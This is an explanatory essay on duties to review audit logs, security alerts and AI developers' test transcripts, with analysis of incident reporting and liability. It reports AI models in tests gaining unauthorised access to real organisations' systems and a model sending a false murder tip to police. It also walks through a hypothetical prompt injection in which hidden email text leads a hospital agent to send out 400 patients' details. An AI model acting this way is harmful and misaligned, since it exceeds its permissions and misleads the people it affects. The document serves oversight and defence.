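A fine does not compensate the rejected applicant. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for injured people to obtain evidence and prove fault, but withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which, like the UK's Consumer Protection Act, holds producers liable without proof of carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new version into national law, and it will cover products, including software, sold after that date. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. Claimants must still show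 that the defect or the causal link is likely, although Htin describes this rule as shifting the burden to the developer.

The directive could help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software. It would not normally help the applicant, because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not the loss of a job opportunity. It also applies only to defective products, so a hospital or retailer would not be liable under it merely for carelessly reviewing the output of a system that was not defective.

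The applicant has better options against the retailer. Article 82 of the GDPR provides compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach, including an unlawful automated decision. The applicant must prove actual damage, which may be difficult without showing that a careful recruiter would have offered an interview. Under EU discrimination law, an applicant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. The retailer would then have to justify the rejection, and a recruiter who had never opened the application could not help.

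## Audit logs that hospitals and card processors must read

Hospitals and companies that handle card payments must keep audit logs and review them. This obligation is stricter than the one in data protection law. A retailer that has to prove its recruiters took a real part in decisions needs records of their work, but data protection law does not require anyone to read those records every week.

Audit logs can help investigators reconstruct a breach afterwards, but they can help stop one in progress only if somebody checks them. In March 2023, attackers broke into Perry Johnson & Associates (PJ&A), a US company that held medical records for hospitals. Its security software recorded their activity, but PJ&A had not set it up to alert staff, according to Cybernews' *Healthcare company faces $10M penalty over failure to protect patient data*. The company found out two months later, when the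 attackers contacted it. The breach affected 13.3 million patients. PJ&A settled with four states for $300,000 in November 2026 and will owe another $9.7 million if it breaks the terms or misstated its finances, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

### The US health-privacy rule

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds most US healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. 45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) requires them to have procedures to "regularly review" the records of what happens in their computer systems. These records include audit logs, reports of who has accessed data, and reports that track security incidents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) labels this provision "Required". Some other HIPAA safeguards are labelled "addressable", so an organisation can adopt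 an alternative if it documents a good reason.

A separate provision, 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing patient data. MUHC's *Information System Activity Review Overview*, a policy of the University of Missouri's hospital system, explains that 164.312(b) requires a system to be able to log activity, while the review provision covers the process of reading the logs. A hospital with logging software could therefore still break the review provision if nobody reads the logs.

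The rule does not specify which events to log or how often to review them. *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), leaves both to each organisation's analysis of its own risks. The University of Rhode Island's policy, for example, requires its health units to define who reviews the records, what activity counts as significant, and how staff identify, report and preserve it. The units must keep documentation of their reviews for at least six years, and wherever possible nobody should review their own account's activity.

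### A year of daily access at Memorial Healthcare System

Memorial Healthcare System runs six hospitals in South Florida and gave staff at affiliated doctors' offices access to its patient records. After one of them left, somebody used that person's login every day from April 2011 to April 2012 without Memorial noticing, and accessed the records of 80,000 people, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017).

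Memorial found this only after discovering that two of its own employees had looked at patient data improperly, which it reported in April 2012. Its investigation then identified 12 users at affiliated offices whose improper access potentially affected another 105,646 people, as Faegre Drinker's *Costly Failure to Safeguard Protected Health Information from Unauthorized Staff* (2017) recounts. The total came to 115,143. The data included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, and some of the access led to federal charges of selling patient information and filing fraudulent tax returns.

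HHS found that Memorial had failed to regularly review records of activity by its own workforce and by users at affiliated practices, and to implement procedures for reviewing and ending users' access. Memorial had itself identified the risk several times in risk analyses between 2007 and 2012. It paid $5.5 million, about $48 for each person affected, and agreed to a three-year corrective plan. The settlement resolved "potential violations", so no court decided whether Memorial had broken the law.

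A reviewer paying ordinary attention could have caught this. Spread evenly over a year, 80,000 people is about 220 a day, a lot for one account at a doctor's office. A simple comparison of active accounts with current staff lists would also have exposed the login, if the office had told Memorial that the employee had left. Software can make that comparison every night, but somebody has to set it up, keep the lists current and call the office when a name does not match.

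### Enforcement since Memorial

A patient's complaint in 2018 revealed a similar lapse at BayCare, another Florida health system. She said a stranger had contacted her with photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. The login used to view the records belonged to a former non-clinical employee of a doctors' practice. HHS (2025) listed failure to review activity records regularly among BayCare's potential violations, and BayCare paid $800,000.

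The most recent settlement on this ground came on 29 October 2026. Lehigh Valley Health Network, a Pennsylvania hospital group, paid HHS $800,000 over a ransomware attack in February 2023. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) lists five findings: no adequate risk analysis, no procedures for regularly reviewing system activity, an impermissible disclosure of patient data, and late notice to both patients and HHS. The attackers had published clinical photographs of patients when the network did not pay the ransom quickly enough. Patients had already obtained a $65 million settlement in 2024, but their lawsuit concerned the network's security in general and its refusal to pay in time, so that sum was not paid specifically for a failure to review logs.

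These settlements show that regulators enforce the duty, but they give little guidance on how carefully a hospital must read its logs. HHS accused each organisation of failing to review them regularly, not of overlooking a suspicious entry. The cases also began with a breach or a complaint, so a hospital that never reads its logs is unlikely to face a penalty without one.

An audit log is of little use if it does not show who acted. In November 2026, Legal 500's *OCR Settles HIPAA Security Rule Violations For $700K* (2026) described a settlement with a genetic testing company that had not given each user a unique name or number. Someone reviewing the company's logs might not have been able to tell which employee had taken an action.

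### Daily review under the payment-card standard

The card companies' Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Version 4 requires daily review of all security events and of the logs from systems that handle card data, critical systems, and systems that perform security functions, such as firewalls and login servers. For other systems, each business sets the review frequency based on its own risk analysis. It must keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis.

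Since 31 March 2025 the standard has required businesses to use automated mechanisms for the daily reviews, so manual review alone no longer complies. The Australian bank and casino group similarly broke the law by lacking adequate automated monitoring. The change is sensible because a busy payment system can record millions of events a day.

People still decide what the software should flag, investigate what it flags, and document what they found and did. Mistakes in deciding what to flag are hard to notice. If a rule raises an alert when an account reads more than 200 card numbers in an hour, an intruder who reads 150 an hour can take 3,600 a day without triggering it. An analyst who takes the lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong makes an error of omission, but the person who chose the threshold contributed to it.

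The retailer Target failed at the second job in 2013. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014) reported that Target's new detection software had flagged the attackers' malware. Specialists in Bangalore passed the warning to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it in time. An assessor had certified Target as compliant with the card standard that September, about two months before the theft. State attorneys general similarly faulted the genetic testing company 23andMe for poor logging and for failing to investigate a massive spike in login attempts. The company agreed to an $18 million settlement, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $18 Million From 23andMe*.

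The card standard binds a shop by contract. The shop agrees to it in its contract with the bank that processes its card payments, and the bank has a similar agreement with the card companies. A shop that does not comply can have to pay its bank charges or lose the ability to take cards. After its 2013 data breach, Target agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that issued Visa cards. Cardholders are not parties to these contracts and normally cannot sue under them, though a court may treat the standard as evidence of reasonable care. A few US states have gone further. A Nevada statute, for example, requires businesses that accept cards to comply.

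### Why security teams have too many alerts

Software that reads logs moves the work from millions of events to a queue of alerts, and the queue can also be too long. Axelsson explained the arithmetic in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Suppose that a system records a million events a day and 20 of them belong to an attack. The software flags all 20, but it also flags one harmless event in every 1,000:

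20 ÷ (20 + 1,000) = about 2%

About 98 per cent of the alerts are false, even though the software flags only one in 1,000 harmless events. For two-thirds of the alerts to be genuine, it would have to flag only one in 100,000.

Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that one security centre received over four years (*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, 2024). The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and knew of only 11 successful attacks in that time. Most alerts came from failed attempts or legitimate activity, but these figures do not give a false-positive rate, because one attack can set off many alerts.

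For *99% False Positives* (2022), whose title comes from a practitioner's estimate, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in security centres and interviewed 21. In many of the alarms these people complained about, the software had correctly detected what its rule described, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. An administrator who copies a large database at midnight may be stealing it or making a scheduled backup. An analyst needs to know the organisation to tell which, and better detection alone will not remove such alerts.

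Most figures on uninvestigated alerts come from companies that sell security software. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts by one such company, Vectra AI, teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said they could not deal with 67 per cent of them. The percentage is a rough indication at best, because analysts were estimating their own workload and the company had a product to sell.

### One shift's queue

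Suppose two analysts at a hospital group begin an eight-hour shift with 600 alerts to review, six of them genuine. Each analyst spends an hour on breaks and handovers, which leaves 840 minutes of combined review time. An analyst who spends five minutes on a genuine alert recognises it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for one who hurries. All the figures are invented.

| How they use the 840 minutes | Alerts examined | Genuine alerts among them | Expected catches |
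|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival, 5 minutes each | 168 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Every alert, 1.4 minutes each | 600 | 6 | 2.4 |
| The 168 that software ranks highest, 5 minutes each | 168 | 5 | 4 |

Ranking works best here because the software puts five of the six genuine alerts near the top. The analysts don't look at the other 432 alerts, which include the sixth genuine one. If the ranking is poor, they could catch fewer genuine alerts than by hurrying through everything, so they should spend some of the shift on a random sample of low-ranked alerts. The table also understates the work, since a genuine alert can take hours to investigate once somebody recognises it.

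The analysts can shorten the queue. If 300 of the alerts come from one rule that flags nurses who log in from home, they could rewrite the rule to ignore approved devices. The remaining 300 alerts would then get 2.8 minutes each. The analysts should record why they changed the rule, because an investigator may later ask why the hospital stopped looking at those logins.

They should also mark the 432 unopened alerts as unexamined. Closing them in bulk as "reviewed" would create a false record, as when a doctor signs a file without opening it. An accurate record protects the analysts, who probably took reasonable care with the time they had. It is less favorable to the hospital, because it proves that managers knew how many alerts went unread.

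Hospitals can test whether their log review works by planting suspicious events. For example, they can create a file for a fictitious patient whom no employee has a reason to look up, have a tester open it, and see whether anyone asks why. Unlike a planted sentence in a police report, a fictitious patient's file cannot mislead a court.

Some evidence suggests that prompt follow-up changes behaviour. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 employees of a US medical centre whom software had flagged for opening patient files without authorisation. Of the 219 who received a warning email, 2 per cent did it again, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The study covered only one institution, and the employees may simply have been curious. A warning email would be less likely to deter a thief using somebody else's login.

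### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more detailed about creating logs than about reading them. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. Like the other high-risk rules, Article 12 will not apply before December 2027.

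Article 12 lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. These logs must record when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a recruitment system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months is a short time to keep evidence of slow misuse. If Memorial had kept only the last six months of its logs, it would have lost about half the evidence of what had been opened with the former employee's login.

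None of these articles expressly requires anybody to read the logs. Article 26(5) comes closest. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Article 13 requires those instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If a provider's instructions require weekly checks of a recruitment system's logs, a retailer that ignores them is in breach. If the instructions don't cover log checks, the retailer could argue that it monitors the system in other ways, such as by sampling decisions and following up complaints.

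| | HIPAA | PCI DSS 4 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express duty to review logs | Yes | Yes | No |
| How often | "Regularly" | Daily for the most important systems | Not specified |
| Minimum time to keep logs | Not specified | 12 months | Six months |
| Who enforces it | HHS | Banks and card companies | National regulators |

The weak wording affects other duties, including incident reporting. A deployer must report a serious incident immediately once it has "identified" one, so a company that never opens its logs may never have to report. A regulator could still argue that the company had failed to monitor the system, but would first have to learn of the incident from somebody else.

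### What the log of an AI agent must contain

An ordinary audit log may give a reviewer enough information to question an employee, who can explain why they opened a file. An AI agent can take hundreds of actions on one instruction, and the reviewer cannot rely on its later explanation, because a language model can produce a plausible account that does not match what caused its behaviour.

Suppose that a hospital clerk asks an agent to move a patient's appointment. The agent reads the patient's email, which contains hidden text telling it to send a contact list to an outside address, and it sends the details of 400 patients. A conventional log might show only that the scheduling account opened 400 records and sent a message. To reconstruct what happened, the reviewer needs much more:

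| What the log should record | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|
| The clerk's identity, the agent's own identity and the exact request | The clerk asked only for a new appointment |
| The model version, its standing instructions and its permissions | The agent had permission to export contact details |
| Everything the agent read, and where it came from | The instruction to send the list came from the email |
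| Each command the agent issued, with its details and result | The agent exported 400 records, and the message went out |
| Any approval, with what the approver saw | Nobody approved the message, or somebody approved a summary that omitted the attachment |

Each entry also needs a time and a link to the entry that led to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this chain "decision–action lineage". The chain runs from the source data through the model's inference and the agent's decision to the action and its effects, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The book also distinguishes a model's output from the agent's decision and the agent's action. A reviewer can tell which safeguard worked only if the log records all three stages. In the hospital example, the model might propose sending the list, the agent's software might accept the proposal, and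 the mail server might still block the message.

The agent should have its own login. If it uses the clerk's, the reviewer cannot tell which actions were the clerk's, the same problem as at the genetic testing company. The agent also should not be able to edit its log. HHS already advises hospitals to restrict access to audit trails so that intruders cannot hide what they did, and the same precaution makes sense for an agent that might follow an intruder's instructions.

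A complete log copies whatever the agent read, which gives the hospital a second set of sensitive patient data. The hospital must protect that data and monitor who reads it. It could store references to patient records instead of full copies, but only if it preserves the version that the agent saw. Otherwise a reviewer who opens the record a month later may see different information from what the agent acted on.

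## Evaluation transcripts and red-team findings at AI developers

AI developers record almost everything their models do during tests, so reviewers usually have plenty of evidence. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed several incidents that its evaluation transcripts had captured weeks or months before anyone at the company noticed them. Hospitals must regularly review their audit logs, but no US law expressly requires AI developers to read their transcripts.

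### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into made-up computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A configuration mistake had given the test machines internet access they were not meant to have.

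| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An incident occurs that Anthropic will not find until August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July occurs |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner, Irregular, and the three organisations |
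| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

The April transcripts had existed for about three months when Anthropic looked for the incidents and found them within a day. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

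A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had previously monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. If software checks a random 10 per cent of transcripts (an invented figure), an incident confined to one test run has a 90 per cent chance of going unchecked. Checking afterwards also means the company can only limit the damage.

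In September Anthropic reported that its July search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the January incident in them. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

In another case, Anthropic did not create the records reviewers would have needed. From May 2025 to April 2026, its safeguards against misuse for biological weapons did not cover contractors who rated and tested its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges. The raw conversations still existed, but nothing flagged the suspicious ones for reviewers.

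### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages. The police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

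Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. It sent the tip five days before it began its July review, but that review covered only cybersecurity tests. Anthropic may have had reasons to take nine days, since it had to establish the facts and notify several other agencies about similar incidents, but in July it took only three days to contact the organisations its models had broken into. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent 11 weeks following a false lead that Anthropic could have disproved from its own records.

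Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic ended the test and added a validation check for future tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic is still scanning transcripts and plans to disclose any new cases it finds.

### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

According to Anthropic's August account, its human reviewers also dismissed some valid warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Training environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring. They can be faulty because, for example, the task has no solution or the scoring rewards the wrong result. Software flagged suspect environments, and a person decided what to do about each one.

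By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, and during that time flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use. It suspects, but has not established, that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

False alarms make this kind of mistake more likely. If 90 per cent of warnings are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one is right 90 per cent of the time but misses every real problem. A manager who measures only how often reviewers are right would rate that reviewer highly. A better check is to have a second person re-examine a sample of dismissed warnings without seeing the first decision. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings, but it has not published how many warnings its reviewers got wrong.

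### The arithmetic of two-stage review

Nobody could have read all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9 per cent. Suppose that people had read those, taking two minutes for each and working 2,000 hours a year:

9,200,000 × 2 minutes = about 306,667 hours

306,667 ÷ 2,000 = about 153 person-years

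Anthropic had Claude do this work. A person would often have needed more than two minutes, since the test runs behind the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Many organisations use a software filter to select material for a human reviewer. Suppose that the filter catches 95 per cent of real incidents and the reviewer recognises 80 per cent of the incidents it passes on:

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

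Out of 100 incidents, the filter misses five and the reviewer misses 19 of the remaining 95, so the company finds 76. Raising the filter's catch rate to 99 per cent would bring the total to only about 79, while raising the reviewer's to 90 per cent would bring it to between 85 and 86.

The multiplication is valid only if the 80 per cent applies to the incidents that reach the reviewer. Suppose the company measured it on all kinds of incident, including ones the filter would have missed. If the reviewer would also have missed those five, the reviewer catches 80 of the 95 that arrive, and the total is 80 per cent. If the reviewer would have caught all five, the total falls to 75 per cent, because those five never reach the reviewer.

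Shared weaknesses matter more when the software and the person both examine everything and either can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, together they catch 99 per cent:

1 − (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.99

If the person misses everything that the software misses, the two together catch only 95 per cent, the same as the software alone. The same overlap could easily occur when one AI model checks the work of another with similar training.

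Serious incidents are extremely rare, so reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them at work than in a test, as cytologists and radiologists did. The calculation leaves out any transcript that never enters the search. If the search covers 90 per cent of the relevant transcripts, the 76 per cent falls to about 68 per cent. Anthropic's July search did not cover the January incident, so more careful reading would not have revealed it.

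A company could read a random sample of the transcripts its filter discarded, but the sample would have to be enormous. If people read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million discarded transcripts and found no incidents, the rate of incidents could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 472,000 transcripts. Planting known incidents takes less work and measures the filter's catch rate. Anthropic did something similar when it tested its new safeguards against the cases in its October report, and Search Engine Journal reports that they blocked every one. But Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result may overstate how well the safeguards would catch a new kind of incident.

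### When the duty to report begins

California and New York have laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state has substantially amended, will apply from January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has |
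| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who normally receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The New York wording appears in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the new office.

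Anthropic's incidents would almost certainly not have qualified under either law. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, SB 53 covers loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic reported no injuries, no damage on that scale and no attempts to evade oversight. New York's amended definition closely follows California's.

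KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident either, and adds that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than this suggests. It applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to bring out that behaviour, so a developer would still have to report a test that killed someone.

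New York's original bill was broader. It covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Anthropic's break-ins might have met that test, though the false police tip probably would not have.

If the incidents had qualified, Anthropic would have had to report the break-ins, which it identified on 24 July, by 27 July in New York and 8 August in California. It found the police tip on 28 September, so a report on 7 October would have met California's deadline but missed New York's by six days.

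As under the EU's AI Act, a company can delay its duty to report under SB 53 by not looking for incidents. If the April break-in had been a critical incident, the 15 days would not have started until 24 July. New York's rule is stricter once a company has relevant facts, because the company cannot wait for an internal investigation to reach a firm conclusion. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this as an improvement on California's law. But the duty still depends on the company learning those facts. If software flags a transcript on Monday and a reviewer opens it ten days later, New York's Act does not settle when the company learned of the incident. A regulator could argue that it was on Monday, and the company would reply that no person knew then.

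HIPAA has a better rule, which treats a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day it would have known of the breach by exercising reasonable diligence. The notification deadline can therefore pass before anyone at the hospital reads the logs.

Applying that rule to AI developers would require deciding how much reading is reasonable. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that finding incidents can be very expensive. That is a good reason not to expect a perfect search, but it is still reasonable to expect some search, since Anthropic found three of its four incidents within a day of starting to look.

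SB 53 puts some indirect pressure on companies to monitor their test transcripts. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that promised to monitor its test transcripts and did not could face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company writes its own framework, so it can avoid this risk by promising less.

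Other governments may require more. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to EU regulators, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU's reporting duty also has important limitations. On 9 October the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify parties affected by security incidents, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. OpenAI has asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

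### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

Lawsuits are another way, besides reporting laws, to hold a developer responsible for poor monitoring. On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requiring the company to change its development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

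Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports LASST's allegations that OpenAI switched off safeguards for the test and then did not supervise it carefully. The second allegation has some support. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the breach by itself, days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own testing. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began a separate case against five developers in November, also alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the incident.

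The claim relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer system or causes someone else to. LASST also cites Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, which prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes both provisions.

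Knowledge may be the hardest part to prove. Section 1714.46 removes one defence, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a company whose staff were not watching the test can say it did not know. The same fact would help a claimant in a negligence case, because the question there is whether OpenAI should have been watching.

LASST also has to show that it was harmed, because Hugging Face is not part of the lawsuit. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer on a similar basis, because the association had spent staff time countering the insurer's policy. OpenAI can reply that educating the public about AI risks is LASST's normal work.

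### What an ignored finding does in a negligence claim

A red-team finding gives the company that receives it notice of the danger, so that company cannot say, as OpenAI might be able to, that nobody knew what was happening.

Suppose that a tester reports that a supposedly sealed test machine can load a public web page. Checking every machine would cost $2,000, and a break-in at another company would cause a loss of $1 million. Before the report, the developer might reasonably have put the chance of a break-in at one in 10,000. The report raises it to one in 100 (all figures invented). Under the Learned Hand formula:

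Before the report: $1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $100, less than the cost of checking

After the report: $1,000,000 ÷ 100 = $10,000, five times the cost of checking

Not checking has become negligent, even though the machines and the cost are the same. The developer could still reasonably decide not to act on some findings, for example if the weakness is trivial or a repair would cause a worse problem, but it would then need evidence that somebody had considered the matter.

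An ignored finding can also lead to punitive damages, which US courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and inexpensive changes would have made it safer. Ford sold the car without them, and a 13-year-old passenger was severely burned when a Pinto was hit from behind. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld the reduced award.

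California now requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company is liable for them only if a director, officer or senior manager took part in the conduct, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger. A finding might not be enough if only a junior tester saw it, but it could be if a vice-president read it and closed it without giving a reason. English courts award punitive damages much more rarely.

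These rules could discourage companies from testing or from telling senior managers the results. But a developer that does not test can also be negligent, because a court can ask what it should have known. Some companies have their lawyers commission sensitive investigations in the hope of keeping the reports confidential, but this does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, a US bank, to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

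### Directors who never hear about the findings

Delaware company law gives directors a reason to ask for test results. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. Under *In re Caremark* (1996), directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about serious legal problems reaches them. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and consciously ignore what it reveals.

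Shareholders rarely win these claims, but later rulings have made them more credible where safety is central to the business:

| Case | What the shareholders alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) | An ice cream maker's board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people | Allowed to proceed |
| *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) | A drug company's board ignored signs that managers were misreporting trial results | Allowed to proceed |
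| *In re Boeing* (2021) | The board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and ignored the first of two fatal crashes | Allowed to proceed, then settled for $237.5 million |
| *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) | The board of the software company SolarWinds failed to oversee cybersecurity before a major breach | Dismissed |

In *Marchand*, managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its safety team knew about unread transcripts but its directors never asked about testing. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas and must report serious warning signs to their superiors. A head of safety who kept an alarming finding from the board could be personally liable to the company.

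In SolarWinds, the court dismissed such a claim because the directors had not acted in bad faith and the shareholders had not linked the breach to a violation of law by the company. Shareholders of an AI developer would struggle to show such a link for incidents that no reporting law covered. They could argue that breaking into another organisation's computers is itself illegal, and a ruling in LASST's favour would help them. They would still have to show that the directors consciously disregarded the problem. A board that asked for a report, received reassuring but mistaken answers and approved a weak repair was probably only careless. Any damages would go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

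### How to handle a finding

A developer protects itself and others best by making sure that each finding leads to a decision. Suppose again that a tester finds a supposedly sealed machine connected to the internet. A useful record of the finding would look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Severity | High, because a model on this machine could reach outside systems |
| Owner | A named engineer who has authority to stop the tests |
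| Deadline | Disconnect today, check every similar machine within three days |
| Past exposure | Search earlier transcripts from these machines for outside connections |
| Reason for closure | Connection removed, and a second tester failed to reach the internet on 12 May |

A finding's severity should depend on what could happen as well as what has happened. A tester who loads a news page causes no damage, but the same connection could let a model attack a stranger's server. Somebody also has to consider what the weakness may already have allowed. Disconnecting Anthropic's test machines in May would have prevented later incidents, but the organisations affected in January and April would still not have known that they had been affected.

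An owner who has to ask permission to stop a test may lose days. If the owner misses the deadline, the finding should go automatically to a more senior person. Strict deadlines have a precedent in a 2021 order by the US cybersecurity agency, which normally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix newly listed software flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

A reviewer who closes a finding as a false positive should state the evidence that the warning was wrong, so that another person can check it. If the company accepts a risk because a repair costs too much, a named manager should sign that decision and set a date to reconsider it. The person responsible for the repair should not be the only one who can close the finding, because closing it is the quickest way to meet the deadline.

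These records can be used against the company in court, especially if they show repeated extensions. But closing a finding without explanation is usually worse, because a claimant can argue that nobody considered the danger. A written reason also makes it harder for managers to blame the reviewer later.

### Reviewers who are overruled

If a manager closes a finding that the reviewer thinks is serious, the reviewer has normally met their duty to the employer by reporting the problem clearly, and may have to accept the decision. A reviewer who warns someone else could lose their job.

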